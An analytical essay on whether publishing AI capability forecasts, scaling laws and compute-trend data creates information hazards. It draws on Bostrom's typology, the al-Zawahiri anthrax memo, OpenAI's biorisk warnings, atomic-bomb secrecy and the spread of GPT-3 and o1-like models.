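# Information hazards in publishing AI capability forecasts and trend research

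## What information hazards are and what AI forecasters publish

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard in *Information Hazards* (2011) as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. The usual examples are pathogen genomes and weapon designs. In AI, people also argue about much milder material: forecasts of when AI will reach given abilities, formulas that relate a model's performance to the computing power spent on it, and records of how fast that spending is growing. Some think publishing such work draws money, talent or malicious interest toward a dangerous technology. Others answer that AI companies already know most of it, and that publication mainly informs governments and the public.

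In June 2022, *Announcing Epoch* (Sevilla, Villalobos and colleagues, 2022) introduced a research organisation, now called Epoch AI, that would gather data on machine learning trends and build quantitative forecasts of advanced AI. The announcement mentioned that The Economist had featured the team's work. Two days later a commenter with the username ofer asked how the team decided what to analyse and how to present it. Such analyses could do a lot of good, ofer wrote, but getting many people "more hyped about scaling up ML models" could be counterproductive, and The Economist had shown Epoch's work under the title "The blessings of scale".

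That title belonged to one chart in The Economist's *They can have abilities their creators did not foresee*, a long article on large AI models. The chart plotted the estimated computing power used for selected AI systems since 1950, using data that Jaime Sevilla and colleagues had already published. The article included the views of enthusiasts and of critics concerned about bias and the pursuit of size for its own sake. ofer did not claim that the article had done net harm. Sevilla replied the same day, describing Epoch's internal review and arguing that talk of scaling was "unlikely to goad major companies to invest much more in AI" because their incentives were already huge.

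### Bostrom's types, and what falls outside them

Bostrom sorted information hazards partly by the way the information travels. Five of his types matter for AI forecasting:

- Data hazard: specific data create the risk, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen.
- Idea hazard: a general idea is enough without the details, such as the idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb.
- Attention hazard: drawing notice to something raises the risk even if it is already public. A loud debate about defence against viral attacks may suggest to an attacker that viruses are a promising weapon.
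- Template hazard: people copy a pattern they can observe, as when a firm imitates the way a competitor organises its work.
- Signalling hazard: an act reveals something about the person who does it. Serious academics may avoid a topic that attracts crackpots, for fear of looking like crackpots themselves, and the topic then goes unstudied.

The chart in The Economist may be an attention hazard, because anyone could already look up the data. Bostrom's term "evocation hazard", for harm that comes from how someone words or presents information, may fit ofer's complaint better. The complaint was about the title, and a duller one would have left the numbers unchanged. Neither label settles whether to publish, because Bostrom catalogued harms and left others to weigh them against benefits.

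The definition excludes false information, as the research group Convergence Analysis clarifies in its guide to the concept. This makes the definition slightly awkward to apply to forecasts. An estimate of the computing power behind a model is right or wrong on the day it appears, whereas "even odds by 2035" can only be well or badly supported until 2035 comes. A forecast can truthfully convey the evidence behind it and the fact that informed people hold that view, and any information hazard lies in those two things. If investors lose money because a forecast is mistaken, the harm is real, but it comes from error rather than from true information.

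Hype, by contrast, is enthusiasm that goes beyond the evidence. Accurate data can add to hype, but critics of hype can use it too. For example, *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI* (2024), a critique of the race to build larger models, uses Epoch's data to show how expensive they have become to run.

Some forecasts help bring about what they predict. For example, a chipmaker might read that demand for AI chips will double and build more factories, making chips cheaper and so creating the demand. Ordinary information hazards don't work this way, since publishing a pathogen's genome doesn't change it. The two kinds of hazard are harder to separate in AI trend research because of how researchers make the data.

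### Trend data, timelines and capability evaluations

Epoch's database of AI models began as a list of about a hundred important papers and by November 2026 covered more than 3,700 models, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Its central quantity is training compute, the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Companies seldom publish this figure, so Epoch often has to estimate it. In *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI*, a 2024 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, Sevilla explained how Epoch did this for Google's Gemini Ultra. The researchers guessed how many chips Google had used and for how long. Separately, they estimated the compute by comparing the model's test scores with those of models whose compute they knew. Both methods gave about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, though Sevilla warned that this could be off by a factor of five.

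Enough of these estimates together show a trend. Sevilla estimated that training compute grew about fourfold a year, while hardware improved by only about 35% a year. On a logarithmic scale, better chips therefore account for about a fifth of the growth. Longer training runs and less precise arithmetic explain some of the rest, but the largest factor is increased spending by companies. Charts of training compute therefore largely reflect investment decisions, and some of the people who make those decisions read them.

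Regulators can use the same data to choose a compute threshold, a level of training compute above which legal duties apply, and competitors can use them to estimate roughly what it would cost to keep up. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) listed 81 models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP, which costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, and another 86 that might exceed that level. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic had spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

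Timelines are forecasts, usually probability distributions, of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. Some forecasters survey experts or reason by analogy with older technologies. Others start from compute, an approach Sevilla described to Filan. An AI that could take over scientific work from humans will probably need between 10²⁶ and 10⁴⁰ FLOP of training, so the forecaster spreads probability over that range and then estimates when training runs will reach each point in it. Six years of fourfold annual growth from Gemini Ultra's 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP gives about 2 × 10²⁹ by the end of the decade, in line with Sevilla's rough figure of 10²⁹. Growth has to slow after that, because spending can't grow faster than the whole economy for long. The resulting forecast is imprecise (Sevilla's own window for the later growth was 2030 to 2050), but ministries can use it to plan, students to choose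 careers, and investors to decide whether to invest early.

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, sometimes including dangerous things such as helping with a cyberattack. The one that forecasters cite most is the time horizon, from the research organisation METR. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled humans on a set of mostly software tasks and ran AI models on the same tasks. For each model, they estimated the task length, measured in human time, at which it succeeds half the time. For OpenAI's o3 this was about 110 minutes, though o3 may finish such a task much sooner. The horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A working month is about 167 hours, or six and a half doublings from 110 minutes, so on that trend AI would reach month-long tasks in a little under four years. Kwa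 and colleagues said this would happen within five years.

Other people quickly reuse such a curve. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of the software business, extends METR's trend to tasks that take a working day, week, month and year, to examine when AI agents might change what companies buy. By then, METR was excluding models with horizons above 16 hours when it fitted the trend.

How far readers can rely on the straight line is less certain. The 80% horizon is much shorter than the 50% one, and is the more useful figure for someone who needs dependable work. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) examines this gap. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also dropped METR's assumption that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. On 228 tasks and 26 AIs,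 they found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes and climbs steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains, and a reader who treats every doubling as an equal step will misjudge the pace of progress.

### A scaling law, and why it makes large training runs easier to fund

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, its training data and the compute used. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, working at DeepMind, trained over 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted this one:

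L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. A/N^α is the loss added by the model's finite size, and B/D^β is the loss added by finite training data. These terms shrink as N and D grow, respectively. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so compute is C ≈ 6ND, and a developer with a fixed compute budget can train a larger model only by using less data.

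In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch (2024) recovered 240 of DeepMind's data points by reading positions and colours off a figure in its paper, then refitted the formula. DeepMind's constants turned out to be wrong because the fitting program had stopped too early. They implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, when the right answer was about 20. An outside trend-research group had thus published a more accurate version of a developer's formula using only the developer's published paper. The correction probably didn't help anyone much in building models, because DeepMind's paper had reached about the right ratio by two other methods, and DeepMind had trained its model Chinchilla at 20 tokens per parameter.

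With the corrected constants, the formula becomes L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658. The table shows the results for Chinchilla, for DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, and for two imaginary successors.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (6ND) | Size penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ | 0.0503 | 0.1321 | 1.9996 |
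| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 0.0815 | 0.0752 | 1.9739 |
| Ten times Chinchilla's compute | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 0.0546 | 0.0493 | 1.9211 |
| A hundred times | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 0.0366 | 0.0324 | 1.8862 |

Gopher was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. Chinchilla was a quarter of the size and trained on more than four times as much text with a similar compute budget, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. Further down the table, each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the remaining loss above the floor. The returns diminish, but a developer can calculate them before paying for a training run.

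Confidence in how a model will turn out can decide whether a company funds its training. Suppose a training run costs $100 million and the model would be worth $300 million if it came out as hoped, and nothing otherwise. A board that puts the chance of success at one in four expects $75 million back and declines. If it puts the chance at one in two, it expects $150 million and agrees, even though the price and the technology are the same. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, calls this "de-risking", because a known sum buys a fairly predictable return, unlike in most speculative research. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (Bowman, 2023) notes that OpenAI predicted a key measure of GPT-4's performance from small models that together took about 0.1% of GPT-4's resources, and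 calls such predictions "a powerful tool for driving investment".

However, predicting a model's loss is not enough to predict its commercial value. Ganguli and colleagues noted that versions of GPT-3 below 6 billion parameters got three-digit addition right less than 1% of the time, the 13-billion version 8%, and the 175-billion version 80%, a jump that could not be predicted from the smooth loss curve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though it had improved about as much as scaling laws predicted. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) also reports tests in which the formula became less reliable the further it was extended beyond the compute of the models used to fit it.

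The claim that scaling laws drive investment comes mostly from people close to the industry describing what they see. Their accounts are credible, but they don't separate the effect of a published formula from the effect of products that worked. Bowman also says GPT-4's development helped prompt a multi-billion-dollar investment in OpenAI, and a working system may well have impressed investors more than a scaling curve did.

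### What to ask of a publication

Nonlinear, an incubator for projects concerned with the long-term future, suggests in its survey of the literature on information hazards that a researcher first ask how large an effect the information could have, and then how many people already have it or soon will anyway. It also warns specialists not to assume that information is widely known just because they know it or anyone could look it up. For example, researchers at the big AI companies probably learned little from the chart in The Economist, but a minister or a fund manager may never have seen the trend before. The minister might then have written a rule, or the fund manager bought shares, because of it.

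The dispute over any forecast, formula or dataset is about who receives it, what it tells them that they didn't already know, what they then do, and whether that is better or worse than what would have happened if the researchers had not published it.

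## When drawing attention to a capability does harm

People who worry about AI forecasts seldom claim that the forecasts contain secrets. Their worry is that a forecast makes the wrong people take notice. The argument has five premises:

1. Someone who could act on a capability is not yet looking at it. This is false if everybody with the money or skill is already working on it.
2. The publication makes them look. This is false if they never see it, don't believe it, or would have learned the same thing from a product launch a week later.
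3. They then put in effort that they would not otherwise have made. This is false if they read it and move on.
4. The effort leads to harm sooner or more often. This is false if the project fails, or if it takes people away from something just as dangerous.
5. What defenders gain does not make up for the harm. This is false if defenders hadn't noticed the capability either and can do more with the warning than attackers can.

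The argument is less fragile than its five required conditions make it look, because the first four need to be true of only one reader, and a publication may have a hundred thousand. The publisher will probably never find out who that reader was.

### Why public facts can lie unused

Bostrom points out that there are countless ways to do harm, so an adversary has to search for one worth pursuing, and drawing attention to a technology can shorten that search. Suppose only one of fifty technologies would suit a group, and the group can investigate only five. If it picks at random, it has a one in ten chance of finding the right one. If a source it trusts then publishes a shortlist of five that has an even chance of including the right one, the group's chance rises to one in two, even though information about all five was already public. The source has to be credible, so an AI company's forecast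 about its own next model is more useful to an adversary than a columnist's guess.

Attention alone can evidently move money. *Contagious Speculation and a Cure for Cancer* (Huberman and Regev, 2001) describes the effect of a New York Times article about possible cancer drugs from EntreMed, a small biotechnology firm, which ran on a Sunday in May 1998. EntreMed's shares had closed at about $12 on Friday. They opened at $85 on Monday, closed near $52, and were still above $30 three weeks later. The journal Nature and The New York Times had both reported the breakthrough more than five months earlier. The Nature paper had raised the price by only 28%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EntreMed Stock Rides Wave of Optimism About 2 Drugs*, and EntreMed's finance chief attributed the second jump to awareness, since there were no new findings. Investors in AI may be harder to sway, because training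 a large AI model takes a long period of hiring and building, whereas buying a share takes a minute.

Esvelt (2018), in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, makes a similar point about biology. Researchers had assembled horsepox, a relative of smallpox, in the laboratory. Specialists already knew this was possible, because others had assembled far larger genomes. Most people had not linked that work to dangerous viruses until news articles made the connection. Esvelt believes each new citation of a public hazard makes it a little easier to find, so he left the references out of one paragraph of his article.

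### Investors and attackers read the same forecasts

A forecast that AI will soon master skilled laboratory work may interest both investors and would-be attackers. An investor who believes the forecast must spend a great deal and wait for results. Any harm from that investment comes through faster AI development, and depends partly on whether progress later slows again. The leading AI companies are already committed, so the forecast does this kind of harm only if it draws in someone else, such as a sovereign wealth fund that had not considered AI before.

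If the forecast is right, a company will build the model, and an attacker will only have to try it. But the attacker can do little until the model exists, while a health ministry can start preparing the day the forecast appears.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that published research most helps attackers in a "Goldilocks zone" of moderate skill, because the most skilled would have worked it out for themselves and the least skilled can't use it. They were writing about deliberate misuse, but the idea also fits investors. A forecast is most likely to sway a firm that can afford to train a large model and hasn't been following the trend.

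### The al-Zawahiri memo

The best-known evidence that a warning gave an attacker an idea is a message that Ayman al-Zawahiri, then a senior figure in al-Qaeda, sent to its military chief, Muhammad Atif, on 15 April 1999. Alan Cullison, a Wall Street Journal reporter, found it after the American-led invasion of Afghanistan on one of two computers he had bought in Kabul. Al-Zawahiri had been reading about biological weapons. He wrote that, despite their extreme danger, "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew ..." by repeatedly expressing concern that they were simple to make from common materials.

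Pita and Gunaratna (2009) quote the message at length in *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* and suggest that al-Zawahiri may have had William Cohen in mind. In November 1997 Cohen, then US Secretary of Defense, held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the city's people.

*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) states without qualification that American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start its programme. One sentence in one message is weak evidence for that claim. Al-Qaeda had set up a committee on weapons of mass destruction in the early 1990s, and Osama bin Laden had called acquiring them a religious duty in 1998. George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, traced the group's interest to the 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway by the Japanese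 cult Aum Shinrikyo. Al-Qaeda was therefore already looking for weapons of this general kind. The American warnings may have led it to give biological weapons higher priority, which is how Bostrom would expect an attention hazard to work.

The programme began in May 1999 with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. Al-Qaeda's first recruit, a Pakistani microbiologist, failed to obtain what he needed, and al-Zawahiri dropped him in 2000. A second man took over, but al-Qaeda had to abandon his laboratory when the invasion of Afghanistan began in October 2001. A US commission later concluded that the programme had got further than intelligence agencies had thought. The warnings had attracted attention and effort, but there is no good evidence that the programme ever produced a usable weapon.

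Some of the claims that attracted al-Zawahiri were also false. The weapons were not simple to make, as al-Qaeda discovered, and Cohen had greatly exaggerated what his bag could do. Bostrom's definition of an information hazard covers only true information, so it leaves out the exaggeration, which may have accounted for much of al-Zawahiri's interest. A warning that accurately described the difficulty might have interested him less and served defenders just as well.

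Lewis and colleagues give a second example, in which the effort to develop biological weapons succeeded. When Western powers publicly renounced these weapons in the Geneva Protocol of 1925, Japan took this as a sign that they were useful, then developed them and used them in the Second World War. Unlike al-Qaeda, Japan had the scientists, money and institutions of a state.

### Warnings that AI could soon help make biological weapons

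OpenAI issued a prominent warning on 18 June 2025 in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*. It expected its upcoming models to reach its "High" capability level, at which a model could meaningfully help a novice with basic training to create a biological or chemical threat. It added that access to laboratories and materials was still a barrier, and that its assessments relied on assumptions that are hard to test. It withheld details that might help people get round its safeguards.

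The news coverage was blunter. Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) changed "upcoming" to "imminent" in its headline and began with the danger from people "who don't really understand what they're doing". The supposed ease of making biological weapons was also what caught al-Zawahiri's attention in 1999.

OpenAI also tried to direct attention towards defence. It called for better screening of DNA orders and earlier detection of new pathogens, announced a biodefence summit for July, and told founders that safety and security were becoming sectors that "will pencil out for investors". A year later it published an action plan, OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026). Meanwhile, OpenAI had adopted the forecast as policy. In OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5*, a safety report on a model for biological research, the company said it was treating both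 that model and GPT-5.5 as High.

There is no public evidence that this warning, or others like it since 2025, changed what any attacker did. Terrorists do use AI. Antonia Juelich, a Cambridge researcher, interviewed 27 former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram and reported in July 2026 that they had used AI to plan attacks and design explosives. Members of Islamic State had trained them in person. None of this involved biological weapons. Nothing suggests that a forecast prompted it, and chatbots are well known enough for terrorists to find them without one.

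But the lack of evidence doesn't settle much. Al-Zawahiri's message came to light only because a reporter happened to buy a computer that contained it, more than two years after al-Zawahiri wrote it. OpenAI monitors its products for suspicious biological requests, so it could run a better test by comparing the number of these requests in the weeks before and after 18 June 2025. A rise might come from journalists and curious people. If there were no rise, that would count against the idea that such warnings attract attackers, at least to OpenAI's own products.

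Al-Qaeda's failure is also less reassuring than it seems, because its programme was short of expertise, which OpenAI expected its models to supply. If a model can lift a novice into the Goldilocks zone, attention that was once harmless may become dangerous. Pita and Gunaratna stress that such a programme needs many different specialists, and that even the American and Soviet programmes ran into serious trouble. The argument depends more on how much of that difficulty AI removes than on how many people read the warning.

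Disclosing a software flaw often helps defenders more than attackers, because the software's maker can often repair it within weeks and send the repair to every user. Shevlane and Dafoe warn AI researchers against assuming that the same holds for their field. A forecast that AI will soon be good at hacking doesn't identify any flaw to repair. It gives defenders a reason to install updates faster, but it also gives attackers a general idea that many of them have probably had already. There is no public evidence that forecasts of AI-assisted cyberattacks have changed attackers' behaviour.

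### Saturation, secrecy and what defenders need

One more publication can add little to a danger that is in the news every week, though Bostrom is more wary and treats the amount of "buzz" around an idea as a rough sign of its potential. But heavy coverage also weakens the case for publishing, because, as Shevlane and Dafoe note, sounding the alarm is redundant when defenders already know about the problem. A forecaster can't easily argue that a warning will inform governments but tell attackers nothing new.

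Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the excuse that somebody else would soon publish the same thing. If every researcher reasons that way, everything gets published. They want researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

Keeping quiet also has risks, especially when people notice. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by a former British intelligence officer that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. A milder case in AI came in 2019, when OpenAI announced that it would delay releasing the larger versions of GPT-2, its text-writing model, for fear of misuse. Two master's students at Brown University then built and published their own version to show that holding it back was futile. Lewis and colleagues think late attempts at secrecy are particularly bad, because a public row over whether to release something reveals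 to attackers which approaches experts fear most.

Secrecy can also leave defenders worse off. In 2013 researchers reported what they believed was a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins could not neutralise. They withheld its genetic sequence until somebody had developed a treatment. Lewis and colleagues point out that this limited the number of groups able to work on one. When other laboratories eventually received samples, they found that an existing antitoxin worked, so withholding the sequence had prolonged a false alarm.

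### Turchin's rule and the objections to it

Alexey Turchin, who writes about threats to human survival, proposed in an online post that people should discuss the risks openly and keep dangerous technical details private. His main argument was that defenders need a full list of dangers to set priorities, while an attacker needs working instructions for only one. Open discussion also brings in money and scientists from other fields. Turchin thought so much hazardous material was already public that making things worse would be difficult, and he gave AI risk as an example of a topic too well known for discussion of it to be a hazard.

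Gregory Lewis, the lead author of the biotechnology paper, disagreed in a comment. He argued that many criminals and terrorists are not very clever and may pick up an idea they would never have had themselves, even one that looks obvious to a specialist. He also saw no clear line between general ideas and technical details, because sometimes the idea is the hard part and the rest follows easily. Lewis added that a researcher can publish a secret later but can't take back a publication. He preferred to tell the few people who could reduce the risk, and in biology most of them are known.

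Another commenter rejected the claim that the world is already full of easy instructions for catastrophe, because weapons programmes have struggled even when they already had a suitable pathogen. Since very few violent groups attempt biological weapons at all, this commenter saw a major risk in accidentally persuading others to switch to them. This is the most plausible form of the attention-hazard argument, and al-Zawahiri's message is the closest thing to evidence for it.

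Turchin's replies were mostly practical. He said that the experts best able to judge a complicated idea are too busy to read it, and friends are too kind. People had even advised him not to share an already published study, which he thought left everyone with a poorer understanding of the dangers. *Why EA biosecurity epistemics are whack*, a later post from within the effective altruism movement, similarly argues that without open discussion and feedback, people who work on biological risks may struggle to understand those risks or to tell which precautions work.

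Lewis has the stronger argument when a warning concerns a particular biological danger, because the people who can act on it are few enough to contact individually and the public gains little from the specifics. The argument is harder to apply to a forecast of how fast AI as a whole will advance. Legislators, employers and students all have decisions to make that depend on that pace, and nobody can brief them all in private.

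## What others gain from knowing that a capability is possible

When an AI company shows that its model can do something new, its rivals learn that it is possible, even if the company doesn't explain how. They also learn that money spent on replicating it is less likely to be wasted. This help is called the demonstration effect. Unlike an attention hazard, it can influence people who were already watching closely, because it changes what they believe.

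A rival may also learn roughly how the developer did it, or even get the full recipe, meaning the designs, data and settings needed to repeat the work. Suppose there are three plausible ways to build something, each costs $100 million to try, and only one works. A rival that knows only that one works will need two attempts on average, costing $200 million. If it also knows which one, it will spend $100 million. The full recipe would save part of that $100 million too, because much of it would otherwise go on experiments and failed attempts.

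### Why a demonstration persuades more people than a forecast

A firm might consider a project that costs $100 million and will bring in $400 million if the capability is feasible and nothing if it isn't. If the firm gives feasibility a probability of p, its expected profit is $(400p − 100) million, so it breaks even at 25%. It expects to lose $20 million at 20% and to gain $20 million at 30%. A forecast that raises the firm's estimate from 20% to 30% would therefore lead it to fund a project it would otherwise refuse.

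The same forecast would not change most other firms' decisions. A firm that started at 5% and treated the forecast as equally strong evidence would raise its estimate to only about 8% under Bayes' rule, and would still expect to lose about $67 million. A firm that started at 40% would have gone ahead without the forecast. The forecast changes the decision only for firms that started between about 16% and 25%.

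A successful demonstration might bring all of them to 95%, leaving a 5% chance that a particular firm can't repeat it. The project then has an expected gain of $280 million. Coming second reduces the prize, since the leader will already have customers. But a firm that is 95% confident breaks even on a prize of about $105 million, so the leader would have to take nearly three-quarters of the $400 million to deter that firm.

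Knowing that something works also changes how engineers interpret failure. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) describes how American, British and Soviet teams tried to separate uranium isotopes with centrifuges during the Second World War, ran into practical problems and gave up. After the war, small teams in the United States and the Soviet Union got centrifuges to work with fairly minor changes, and centrifuges became about 50 times as efficient as the other methods. If the wartime teams had known that a working centrifuge was possible, they would have had good reason to look for the fault in their own designs.

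### Was possibility the bomb's most valuable secret?

The atomic bomb is the usual historical example of the demonstration effect. Shapin (2021), in *Loose Talk*, a review of Alex Wellerstein's history of American nuclear secrecy, writes that the bombing of Hiroshima gave away the biggest secret, that such a weapon was possible. Ord also counts feasibility among the most important secrets, because nobody knew even roughly how much a bomb would take. In May 1939 the physicist Francis Perrin estimated the critical mass, the least uranium that can sustain a chain reaction, at 44 tons. Nine months later Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, in Britain, put it at "a pound or two". A government that committed too little would get no weapon for what it had spent.

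The Soviet Union expanded its bomb programme immediately after Hiroshima, which fits the idea that the crucial secret was that a bomb could be built. But other things could also have prompted the expansion: Soviet spies had been reporting on the American project for years, the war was ending, and the United States had just shown that it was willing to use the weapon. Ord also cites an earlier Soviet expansion in 1942. That one followed reports that the Americans, British and Germans were all working on a bomb, but none of them had a working reactor yet, so the Soviets were reacting to their rivals' efforts and not to any success.

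A smaller episode shows more clearly how much it can help to know only that other people think something can be done. In 1940 Soviet physicists calculated that a reactor would need enriched uranium, which they couldn't produce, but they had considered only designs in which the uranium was evenly mixed with the material that slows down neutrons. In 1943 spies reported that the Americans and British were working on reactors that used natural uranium. The Soviet physicists looked at the problem again and, by Ord's account, almost immediately found the answer, a lattice of uranium lumps.

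Other parts of the bomb were harder to work out from a hint. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* reports that spies passed the Soviet Union about 10,000 pages of technical material. Two of them separately supplied the design of the implosion bomb, which uses explosives to compress a ball of plutonium. Having two sources reassured the Soviets that the design wasn't an American trick, and they copied it for their first test in 1949. Ord reports that historians often credit the spying with saving the Soviets one to two years.

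Within a week of Hiroshima, the US government also published the Smyth Report, its official account of the project. The report described isotope separation, reactor construction and plutonium production, but left out implosion. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wanted to protect the most advanced technical secrets. His critics thought the general outline would save the Soviets more time than those secrets would.

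Historians still disagree about who was right. Ord thinks the report was of fairly little use to the Soviets, because spies had already given them much of the information. However, a sentence deleted between its two printings alerted them to one problem. Michael Gordin, whom *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* quotes, sides mostly with Groves's critics. He describes the report as a checklist of problems to solve and a primer for the thousands of engineers and workers whom the Soviet programme drafted. Both views could be correct, since the leading physicists had seen stolen documents and most of those engineers presumably had not.

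Public information could also go unused until someone knew why it mattered. Physicists had disagreed about whether to publish their work on fission. In 1940 an American team published its discovery of neptunium, which decays into plutonium. Soviet scientists noticed the paper only three years later, after spies had told them about plutonium.

After August 1945 every government knew that an atomic bomb was possible. That knowledge could settle whether to start a programme, but it left most of the work still to do. Britain had worked on the American bomb but did not test its own until 1952. France followed in 1960 and China in 1964. Materials mattered a great deal. The Soviets were short of uranium, and the head of their programme thought the supplies they seized in Germany had brought their first plutonium reactor forward by about a year. Shapin quotes Winston Churchill telling Parliament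 in 1945 that the Americans should protect their "practical production methods", which scientists could not hand over as formulas.

### GPT-3 and the companies that followed

The most detailed attempt to measure the effect in AI is *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, which Ben Cottier wrote in 2022 for the research organisation Rethink Priorities. It examines how other developers came to have language models similar to GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, and what helped or hindered them.

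He spent about 500 hours studying nine models, including GPT-3. He used public sources and consulted about 30 experts, of whom about 17 had experience developing large language models. He called a model "GPT-3-like" if its developer had trained it to predict text using at least 10²³ FLOP and a design in which the whole network is active at once. Seven qualified, and he included the other two because they were interesting failures or near misses. For each model he recorded or estimated the compute, cost and team size, and recorded what the developer had published.

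Cottier ranked publicity about GPT-3's abilities first among the factors that had sped up other developers, ahead of donated computing power and free software for training large models. The main obstacle was the cost of compute, followed by a shortage of people with the right skills.

DeepMind and Google were exceptions because they already had the chips, engineers and data. Cottier judged that they were held back by not realising how useful models like GPT-3 were or how predictably such models improved with size. DeepMind then built Gopher and Chinchilla, and Google built PaLM. Cottier's best guess was that GPT-3 brought their work forward by six months, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months.

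Developers with less money took longer. Meta released OPT-175B, the first successful attempt to replicate GPT-3, in May 2022, which by Cottier's count was 23 months after GPT-3's publication. Cottier estimated that OPT-175B's final training run cost $1.7 million, compared with $12 million for GPT-3, partly because chips had improved. EleutherAI, an independent research group, also knew that such a model was possible and tried to replicate GPT-3, but it couldn't get enough computing power.

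The study also gives some idea of how much it helps a replicator to know how a model was trained. Cottier estimated that the compute for GPT-3 cost $49 million including experiments and failed attempts, about four times the cost of the final run. Publishing a model's hyperparameters, the settings that its developers choose before training, would save a replicator perhaps 8% of the compute. He estimated that OpenAI delayed its GPT-3 paper by four months and DeepMind delayed its Gopher paper by nine, and he thought both delays had probably slowed other developers.

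These figures are weak evidence. The six-month speed-up is a judgement, which Cottier supported partly by estimating that GPT-3 arrived 11 months earlier than experts would have expected. That estimate is a weighted average of three others: 25 months, from the average trend in training compute (weighted 30%); 2 months, from a version that allowed for unusually large models (50%); and 12 months, from one researcher's offhand remark (20%). Estimates that far apart leave a lot of uncertainty, and a model can arrive early without speeding up anyone else's work.

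DeepMind may also have needed less persuading than the six-month figure suggests. Geoffrey Irving, a researcher there, told Cottier that colleagues had started scaling up language models before GPT-3 appeared, although GPT-3 gave the organisation an extra push. DeepMind finished training Gopher in December 2020, seven months after GPT-3's announcement. Cottier couldn't tell whether the push came from inside knowledge, from the paper, or from the excitement over examples of GPT-3's output on Twitter. He warned that many of his estimates could be off by a large factor, that all his cases came from one narrow field, and that many of his conclusions rested on argument and intuition.

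The ranking of publicity also mixes two effects, since publicity both attracts attention and spreads proof that a capability is possible. The more convincing finding, which doesn't depend on any of the numbers, is that two companies had everything they needed to build a model like GPT-3 but had not yet done so.

### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI did not publish the full method, but its researchers described the general approach in *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), a public talk that October. They explained that o1 had learned to break problems into steps and correct its own mistakes through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and receives rewards for success.

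On 20 January 2025, four months after o1's release, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a similar model called R1. *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* (2025), from AI researcher Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, describes R1 as a true replication of o1 and roughly comparable to it. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $60. Another reasoning model, Kimi 1.5, came out the same day.

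Lambert concluded that a new technical recipe seldom protects a company for long, because the knowledge usually spreads, given the motivation of "a proof of concept or leaks." If rivals learned from leaks, the release of o1 added little to what they knew, but if they needed a proof of concept, OpenAI could have delayed them by releasing it later.

Rumours about OpenAI's work on reasoning circulated well before it released o1 in September 2024. According to one account, based on a single unnamed source, OpenAI held its methods back for some time, then released the model mistakenly believing that competitors had reached similar results. On this account, the rumours hadn't led to much copying because rivals didn't know how good the results were until they could use the model. Others have argued that the few hints OpenAI gave about its method narrowed the possibilities enough for competitors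 to work out the rest.

DeepSeek's internal records might settle this, but they are not public. Some of its preparation came before o1, since an earlier DeepSeek paper on mathematical reasoning had introduced the reinforcement learning algorithm used for R1. A rival that already had the right tools could still have gained a lot from learning that they were worth using on a much larger scale. If the unnamed source is right, OpenAI underestimated the demonstration effect because it misjudged what its competitors would have done otherwise. A company that expects its competitors to make the same discovery soon will see little harm in announcing it.

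R1 also made o1's secrecy much less useful. DeepSeek published the model and a report describing its four training stages, though it withheld the training data. Meta had similarly offered OPT-175B to researchers on request while OpenAI kept GPT-3 private. In both cases a follower released more than the leader had, so keeping its methods private protected the leader only until a developer with different incentives caught up.

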